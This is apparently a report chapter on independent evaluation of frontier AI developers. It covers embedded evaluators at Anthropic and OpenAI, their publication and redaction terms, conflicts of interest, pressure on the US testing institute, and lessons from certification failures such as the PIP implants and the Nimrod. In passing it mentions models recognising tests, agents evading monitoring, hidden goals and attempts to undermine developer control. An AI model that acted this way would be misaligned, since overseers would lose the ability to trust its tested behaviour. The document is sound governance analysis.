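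A second team could check some of an evaluator's work directly by repeating a sample of the ability tests or rereading a random selection of the transcripts behind a finding. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

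### Six desks at Anthropic

The problem of familiarity is worst with embedded evaluators. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the auditors come to see things as the company does. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, said that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends.

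Anthropic's arrangement with METR encourages this closeness. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic wants its employees to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. There is a good reason for this, since staff are more likely to mention an awkward fact to somebody they know and trust. But as Bonsall argues about rating agencies, a closer relationship can give the checker both more information and more reason to be lenient.

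Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading. Bank inspectors work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, the same power the Gujarat factories had over their auditors.

One remedy for familiarity is to rotate the evaluators. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat's old rules set a three-year limit, and auditors still filed false reports on a huge scale, so rotation clearly isn't enough where the client chooses the replacement. It would also be slow in AI, because a new evaluator may need months to understand how a company trains its models. A quicker precaution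 would be to have colleagues who have never worked in the building review the embedded team's conclusions before publication.

### Disclosure, several evaluators, and too few people

METR's main answer to these criticisms is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. METR (2026) opens its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence", in which it tells readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Such disclosure is easy and should be routine, and it would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. But readers must still decide how much to discount the findings, and few have any basis for doing so. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would at least give readers an outside opinion.

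Using several evaluators should also help. If each of three evaluators had a 30% chance of softening a serious finding, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would soften it would be under 3%. Evaluators from the same small community who all need the same company's permission to continue won't decide independently, so the true figure would be higher. The best additions to a panel are therefore people with different backgrounds and funding sources. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors are a start, although OpenAI chose all four.

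The strongest defence of the present evaluators is that few other people could do the work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR or Apollo Research, estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explains that METR has to compete with those companies for staff because the arguments it assesses increasingly depend on details of how the companies train their models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the amount of money it has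 raised.

A rule that excluded everyone with a friend or a former job at a frontier developer might therefore leave almost nobody who could find a subtle flaw. Some narrower rules would keep much more of that expertise. An evaluator could bar staff from reviewing a company where their spouse or housemate works, and could make new recruits wait a year before reviewing their former employer. In September, for example, Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. That person could spend the first year reviewing other companies' models and still tell colleagues where to look for flaws in Anthropic's.

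### A public institute under pressure

Paying validators from taxes removes their dependence on developers' money but makes them dependent on politicians. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April, within days of a former Anthropic researcher starting as director of CAISI, the American government's AI-testing institute, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. They didn't cite the conflict of interest in having a recent Anthropic employee oversee tests of its models and its rivals', though that would have been a reasonable concern. In June, administration officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the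 president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

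In November, two former government officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science and technology advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

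The account of informal reporting relies on two anonymous sources. Neither it nor the October report includes an example of the White House changing a test result. There is also a reasonable case for the move. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more support.

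The White House wants American companies to lead in AI, so it has a stake in the test results. It has already shown that it can remove the institute's director and stop its reports. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the institute has had only an acting head. A permanent director with a fixed term and a budget set several years ahead would make the institute harder to pressure. Developers could still withhold their models where testing is voluntary.

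## Who decides what a validator may publish?

Suppose a developer commissions ten assessments of a model with a serious flaw, and each assessor has a 30% chance of finding it. Three of them do. If the developer can suppress those three reports, the public sees only the seven honest but favourable ones.

If the developer could not suppress reports, ten favourable ones would be good evidence that the model lacked the flaw. Each assessor has a 70% chance of missing it, so ten independent assessors would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). When the developer can suppress reports, favourable ones accumulate whether or not the model is flawed, so seven of them are very weak evidence. Readers who knew that ten assessments had taken place could at least ask what happened to the other three. A validator's right to disclose that a report exists, or that the developer cut something from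 it, can therefore be nearly as valuable as the right to publish the finding itself.

A veto creates doubt even if the developer never uses it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's harsh October review of its case on misalignment and, to its credit, did not. But a reader of a favourable review written under the same terms can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

### Promises in September, negotiations in October

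Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same day, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

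In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cites in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). Both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

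Reuters had also seen a contract of the kind AI companies already use with evaluators, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put clauses like this in most of their contracts. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a broad definition of "confidential" gives the company something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

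Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together, which confirms part of the account. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI's reply is accurate, its terms had changed since.

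Anonymous accounts of a negotiation are fairly weak evidence of how it will end, since people often open with demands they expect to drop. The terms both companies have since announced are better evidence.

Evaluators also face pressure that isn't written into their contracts. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by a worry that developers might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident if the report went badly for OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence,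 said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms. Reuters describes three tiers of access, each with its own publication rights.

| Tier | Access | Does Anthropic have to approve the report? | Can the evaluator publicly dispute redactions? |
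|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Yes | Not among the announced rights |
| Second | More information | No | Yes |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | No | Yes |

Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is right about METR, but Anthropic can still stop SecureBio from publishing its review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Caution is reasonable there because a detailed account of a model's knowledge of pathogens could help someone misuse it. A right to redact dangerous details would address this problem without giving Anthropic control over SecureBio's verdict.

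Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means the evaluator has to earn more access and better rights from the company it is evaluating, with a report the company can block.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News, these are also the categories in which Anthropic may ask for redactions, but CNA describes them as examples, so the full list may be longer. If the list is complete, the redaction right is narrow, because METR will seldom have seen the material it covers.

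METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Suppose METR writes that Anthropic's monitoring missed 40% of its agents' work in May because it didn't cover one kind of training run, and Anthropic removes the figure and the explanation. METR could still report a large gap in monitoring in May, say that Anthropic removed the details, and add that it saw no good reason for the removal. Readers would know METR's conclusion but couldn't check it. The threat of a public objection should discourage the least defensible redactions, though each objection would reduce Anthropic's goodwill toward METR.

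The review of automated research that METR published on 5 November is a poor test of these terms because it came from an earlier and separate arrangement. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories announced in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information, and the review describes all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic removed information about the causes of its faster progress. That information doesn't obviously count as model architecture, so under the new terms Anthropic might have had to leave more of it in.

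A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's publication terms are a real improvement on a veto, but Anthropic wrote them, decides who gets them, and can end the access that makes them useful.

### What OpenAI's assessors may say

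OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside assessors. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Its role is therefore closer to lending expertise than to validation.

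Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that are used only internally.

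A restriction fixed in advance does less damage than a veto, since it removes favorable and unfavorable findings alike. But OpenAI also decides which models to release. If it tends to hold back the ones that behave badly, the published results will look better than the full set, even though nobody has suppressed a particular finding. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers will read them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

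Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about training will usually contain some confidential detail that gives OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask for a cut.

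Apollo accepted a stricter rule about conversations with OpenAI staff. It can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There is a case for the rule, because an engineer can be mistaken about another team's project, and an evaluator who publishes the mistake as fact will mislead readers. But it is odd to rely on a company's attestation for evidence against that company. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR interviewed staff to find out whether their beliefs differed from the official answers.

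### The terms evaluators asked for

The evaluators had set out five conditions of their own before most of this was settled, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September. By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Some signatories run organisations that want this work, so the letter is partly a bargaining position, but many others are academics with no contract at stake.

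| The letter's condition | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR controls its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce has editorial control, except for redactions and internal-only models |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree publicly | Only METR is in the top tier; SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish | Four assessors, each with a separate subject |
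| Openness about methods, access and terms, with direct contact with the board | METR may describe its limits and dispute redactions | Transluce and Apollo may explain their limits; a board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
| Protection from retaliation | METR takes no money from Anthropic but could lose its access | Transluce takes no payment and can appeal to a board committee |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Roughly met, except that model architecture is off limits | Not met; Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's |

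The letter would allow companies to make redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a process with a time limit. Without that limit, a company could delay a report until the model it describes is out of date. The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. Neither company has announced such a guarantee.

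The letter says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has such business with Anthropic.

Evaluators can use AEF-1, the Forum's standard, to document the conditions they worked under, as Transluce will do in its final report on OpenAI. The letter also cites early adoption by METR and SecureBio. If every evaluator used the standard, readers could tell whether the people who published a favourable report had been free to publish an unfavourable one. Readers can also see from this documentation when a developer has refused to grant evaluators certain rights, although the standard can't force the developer to grant them.

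In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's announcement the next day met the request for openness fairly well. The request for private interviews related to a dispute involving OpenAI that had become public five days earlier.

### Three dismissals and a list of approved employees

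On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged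 open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to share and how. But even without knowing who is right, other employees can conclude that it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. That effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, and it would be just as strong if the dismissals were fully justified but staff didn't know exactly what the rules allowed.

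Employees know things that no document records, such as which test everyone privately thinks is too easy or which alarm the team has learned to ignore. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. By Von Arx's reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

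Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. Suppose 200 people worked on a project, ten of them know about a serious problem, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 200. Even if OpenAI picks the 20 at random, the chance that none of them knows about the problem is about one in three. If one of the ten approaches Apollo instead, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which would presumably reveal to the company who had come forward. Few people would take that risk a month after the company fired its contact with METR.

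A developer could reduce the fear with a written rule against disciplining anyone for answering an embedded evaluator's questions truthfully. The rule could also make the evaluator, who has already signed a confidentiality contract, responsible for protecting trade secrets. Anthropic took a step towards this by telling its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI said in its statement that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

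### What developers need to protect

Developers hold some information that they shouldn't publish. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because some safety-relevant material could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. But a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. A new training method that makes models improve twice as fast would be very valuable to a rival, and the public would also need to know about it to judge how quickly the danger is growing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

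Sam McCandlish made the best case for secrecy when he defended the redactions in METR's November findings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

This is a serious argument, since a safety report that helps everybody accelerate would defeat its own purpose. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular cut. One way to find out would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms. That would give rivals nothing, and someone other than METR and Anthropic could then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

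A private check of this kind wouldn't satisfy Cotra, who argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The methods for measuring these risks are so immature that other researchers need to see the evidence to improve them. Redactions therefore weaken the report they appear in and slow the whole field.

Security details are easier to handle because they usually need protection only temporarily. If an evaluator finds a way for an agent to avoid monitoring, publishing it at once would be reckless, but the danger mostly passes when the developer fixes the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. A fixed delay is much better for readers than permanent deletion.

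The companies also worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that they are discussing two precautions, having the developer's employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Constant observation would ruin private interviews, one of the main reasons to be on site. A ban on simultaneous work would do little harm if it applied to individuals, since METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, each developer could keep one of the few competent evaluators from working with its competitors, and nobody could use the same methods to compare two companies from the inside.

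Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in potentially major stock market flotations. An unfavourable report in the weeks before a share sale could be extremely expensive, so developers will be most tempted to stretch the meaning of "confidential" when investors and the public most need the findings. A contract that limits confidentiality to a few specific categories of information leaves much less room for this than one that covers all non-public information.

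## Who checks the validators?

A validator can have good access, no conflicts of interest and complete freedom to publish, and still be bad at the job. Other industries deal with this through a chain of organisations that check one another. For an electric coffee pot, a committee writes a standard for what a safe pot must do and how to test it. A laboratory tests a sample, and a certifier reviews the results and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. A government or an international agreement then recognises the accreditation, so a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. The American National Academies group these steps into three levels: conformity assessment (which includes testing and certification), accreditation, and recognition.

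Validation depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, point out that a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element gives no confidence in the pot's electrical safety. The laboratory and the certifier could both do flawless work and still approve a dangerous pot. Similarly, the Stanford group's proof about WPA2 was correct but left out key installation.

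ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of checker. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories (ISO, 2017). ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services, but leaves the choice of tests to a "scheme" for each sector (ISO, 2012). Schemes vary a lot. Some include regular tests of samples from the factory and the open market, while others test only one example of the design. ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that confirm claims, including claims about the future, but excludes the results of testing and certification (ISO, 2019).

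Running a biology test on a model would be laboratory work under ISO/IEC 17025, certifying a chatbot would fall under 17065, and checking a claim that next year's misuse risk is low would fall under 17029. All three standards set requirements for the checker, but none defines a safe AI system.

Accreditation bodies need checking too. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), a single new body has run the international recognition arrangement since 1 January 2026, replacing two older bodies. Its members assess each other against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The chain therefore has no final judge, and this mutual checking works only if each member has something to lose when another is careless.

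### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Most of this chain already exists for one kind of AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which ISO (2025) defines as the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses when it provides, develops or uses AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers what auditors have to know, how they handle conflicts of interest, and how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent.

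Suppose a developer's policy is that a committee must review tests for dangerous biological abilities before every release. The auditors can check that the committee exists, that its members are qualified, and that it met before the last release. If the committee approved a dangerous model based on a weak test, the company might still deserve its certificate, because it followed a reasonable process. The certificate is evidence that the company's practice matches its description, but it reveals very little about what the model can do, whether the safeguards work, or whether the tests resemble real use.

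ISO treats certifying an AI product as a separate step from certifying the company's management system. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can use the company's management certificate to avoid repeating checks, but it still has to assess the product.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate from the American firm Schellman. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's misalignment argument is compatible with that certificate, since METR and Schellman examined different things. Management audits are still worth having because some failures in this field are managerial, like the set of transcripts that Anthropic's search missed. A competent auditor might well catch a rule that nobody follows.

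### PIP: a certifier that never tested the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, exploited the difference between a company's system and its product. European law required such manufacturers to get approval from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national government. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its design documents and quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in the documents. About 300,000 women had received PIP implants when French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

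According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A patient who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud by showing that PIP wasn't buying the approved silicone.

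The certifier's inspection failed, but the rules governing it were also weak. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It had to do more only if it had evidence that something might be wrong, and it was unlikely to find such evidence without those checks. TÜV Rheinland said that it too was a victim of the fraud, though French appeal courts found in 2021 that it had been negligent. European rules now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

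An AI developer that wanted to cheat could do the same thing with less effort, by giving auditors one version of a model and customers another. Auditors could do the equivalent of a surprise sample by testing the public product through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer, and comparing the results with those from the official test. A 42001 certificate does not require this, and Brundage and colleagues expect that even an AAL-2 audit would probably miss a determined fraud.

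### AIUC-1 and the people who sell it

Some newer certificates do involve testing the product. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also offers insurance for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agents themselves.

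Certifying an AI agent through quarterly tests is a real improvement on paperwork alone, and should help a business that wants to know, for example, whether a customer-service agent will leak data. Quarterly tests are frequent for certification, but a developer can change an agent's instructions the day after one. The certificate also applies only to a particular agent, so it doesn't show whether the underlying model has hidden goals or how its developer trained it.

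Everybody promoting the arrangement has something to sell. AIUC wrote the standard and profits if companies want the certificate, and the AICPA's members sell SOC 2 examinations. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. But if AIUC bears some of the insurance losses, poor tests will cost it money, which gives it a better incentive than most certifiers have.

Desai's main complaint is that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a firm could assess safeguards it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would probably benefit from such rules because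 it already sells accredited services, but the accord does leave these questions open.

### What counts as a good test?

An accreditation body can check a chemistry laboratory by sending it a water sample with a known amount of lead, but it can't check an AI evaluator this way because nobody has a model with a known chance of causing a catastrophe. It would have to judge the evaluator's methods instead, and governments have only begun to write down what good methods are.

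NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a general standard that would require evaluators to decide what they want to find out and turn it into something they can measure. They would then report what they couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they chose their methods. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but tests only the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure.

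The outline doesn't prescribe particular tests, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. It puts current methods in an appendix, and NIST accepts that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria. An evaluator could probably comply while running a weak test, as long as the report explained the choice. The outline also takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, and these differ from the ones in ISO/IEC 17029. NIST planned to give the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States at ISO/IEC, and after that to have no more influence than any other contributor.

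In a separate programme called AITE, NIST runs the tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE started in July 2026 and tests models on data that developers have never seen. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and developers can volunteer their models. Hidden data makes it much harder to train a model on the answers, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video tasks for public safety, so the results will be little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. NIST warns that early results may not predict real-world performance and that publishing them is not an endorsement.

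The most practical guidance for outside evaluators comes from a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* was complete by the time the group met in Seoul in July 2026. It asks evaluators to:

- define the ability they want to measure before they choose a test
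- check a sample of any AI grader's marks against human judgement
- keep full logs, with the model version and settings
- record whether the safeguards were on
- report any sign that the model noticed the test.

Evaluators usually try many prompts to find one that brings out a model's best performance. If they pick it using the same questions that produce the final score, the winning prompt may simply have been lucky, which is also the problem with private testing on Chatbot Arena. The network therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for experiments and saving the rest for the final score. This makes the final score imprecise for small tests. A set of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score, and a result of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

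The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out how to interpret the results, as well as tests of safeguards, of agents, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much a model helps people compared with an internet search. A validator who followed it would still have no guidance on most of what matters for a claim about misuse or misalignment. The network has not yet settled how evaluators should measure whether a model recognizes a test without saying so, or what they should do first if money is short. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more work on agents.

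No one knows whether following standards like these makes AI systems safer. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether such standards promote trust and innovation. To find out, researchers would need to compare systems affected by a standard with similar systems that weren't, as the economists in Gujarat did with their audit rules.

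### Nimrod: an adviser who didn't read the reports

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently done most of the work on a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have caught the danger.

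Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Thirty years without such a fire show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about one in ten. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed the work over.

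The ministry's independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the key meeting and later supported BAE's work without having read any of its reports. The ministry's own project team also failed to examine the work properly.

The manufacturer's argument and the independent check on it both failed. QinetiQ was working for the ministry and was independent of BAE, so the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat doesn't explain its failure. QinetiQ didn't do the work, and the ministry didn't find out. Readers of an AI evaluation are in a similar position to the ministry, because they rarely know how much of the evidence the evaluators read. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident was unusually open about this.

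### An auditor of auditors

An inspector who asked QinetiQ for its notes on BAE's reports would have found the problem in an afternoon. American accounting firms face this kind of inspection. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection.

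The inspectors sample a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion when they signed it. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the audited company's accounts were wrong. This approach suits AI because an inspector can check whether an evaluator's evidence supports its verdict without knowing the true risk.

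Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and the body could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. It could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat the work with the same access. Until such a body exists, they suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public ratings of audits. The ratings would cover whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and whether a report has enough detail for others to reproduce the audit. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that the body would regulate, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

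Penalties could also drive validators away from the most dangerous systems. Evaluators have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits will make them turn down work where they are needed most. They propose legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, narrow enough that somebody remains liable if things go wrong.

The accounting inspections have at least found plenty to criticise. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across all firms. For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a figure of 66% in 2025. These rates are probably higher than for audits in general, because the inspectors mostly choose risky ones. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit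 inspection results*, give the latest results for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures may not show that inspection works. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspector has become more lenient. The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20% to 8% in one year, when earlier trends pointed to 14–17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge findings in private before a report comes out. The four reports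 were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. The post cites this as a possible sign that some firms got findings removed, but describes the idea as speculation.

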